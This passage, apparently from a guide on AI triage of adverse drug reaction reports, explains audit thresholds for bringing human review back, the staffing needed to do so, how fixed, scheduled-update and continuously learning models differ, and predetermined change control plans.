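The Bureau automated each kind of code at its own pace, which a single target for the whole survey wouldn't have allowed. When automation fell in 2020, people again had to code about a third of the occupations, so an organisation shouldn't assume in its staffing plans that automation will only increase.

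A system that is accurate on its own doesn't necessarily make human reviewers more accurate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Note to Reviewer* explains that the computer's codes were at least as accurate as those of trained staff, but that it was not yet known whether showing staff these codes would make their own coding more accurate.

#### When to bring review back

An agency should decide in advance which audit result will trigger more review. Suppose it expects a 1% error rate and audits 300 cleared reports a month. If it acts on four or more errors, chance alone will trigger more review in about a third of the months. If it waits for seven, false alarms will fall to about one month in 30, and an audit would still have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. A single missed death might justify action whatever the total.

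The agency can then return to full review, retrain the model on recent or difficult cases, or stop using it if repairs cost too much. CIOMS also wants organisations to include important AI systems in their plans for keeping essential work going when something fails.

Fully reviewing the 9,000 cleared reports would take 1,500 hours a month at 10 minutes each, or about ten full-time staff. CIOMS expects AI to reduce the number and experience of people working in pharmacovigilance, so an agency may have lost the assessors it needs in an emergency. It could keep some assessors in practice through blind audits, or arrange for other departments to help. If it has done neither, it should at least know which reports to read first.

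### Fixed models, scheduled updates and continuous learning

A fixed model stays the same until someone replaces it. If a model has scheduled updates, its developers retrain it at set times, for example every six months. A continuously learning model changes as new corrections arrive.

| | Fixed model | Scheduled updates | Continuous learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to new kinds of reports | No | At the next update | Quickly |
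| Testing | Once, then monitoring | Before each release | Has to be largely automatic |
| Effect of a batch of wrong labels | None on the model | Developers can remove them before retraining | May change the model before anyone notices |
| Main risk | It becomes outdated | A new danger appears between updates | It drifts away from the version people tested |

A fixed model still needs monitoring because the reports it receives can change, as they did when the COVID-19 vaccines arrived. For models that learn continuously, CIOMS suggests automatic checks that detect drift and trigger a new validation. The draft Annex 22 would exclude such models from critical manufacturing work.

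For triage of adverse reaction reports, scheduled updates seem safest in most cases. They leave time to settle disagreements, add the results of blind audits and test the new version. Adam and colleagues' results support this, since updates that used only the newest cases made the feedback problem worse. In an emergency, the agency can send a new type of report to human reviewers until the next version is ready.

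#### Planning changes in advance

Developers of medical devices with machine learning can describe future updates in a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA have set out principles for these plans. As CIOMS explains, a plan generally has three parts, shown here with an invented example for triage software:

1. **The planned changes.** Every six months, the developers will retrain the model on newly labelled reports, without changing its inputs or purpose.
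2. **The method for making and testing them.** They will test each version on 3,000 reports that nobody used in development. They will release it only if it finds at least as many serious reports as the old version and does no worse for newborn babies or new medicines.
3. **An assessment of the effects.** Retraining could reduce missed reports but increase false alarms. If the urgent queue grows by more than 10%, the agency will return to the old version.

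The plan makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing test, because the agency has already written down what counts as acceptable. The plan doesn't cover every change. The agency would need a new assessment to use the same software for vaccine reports or to replace the classifier with a language model.

These plans are for devices, and CIOMS says only that the principles "might conceivably be applied" to AI in pharmacovigilance. An agency could voluntarily adopt such plans for its own tools and specify in them which audit results would trigger a return to full review.
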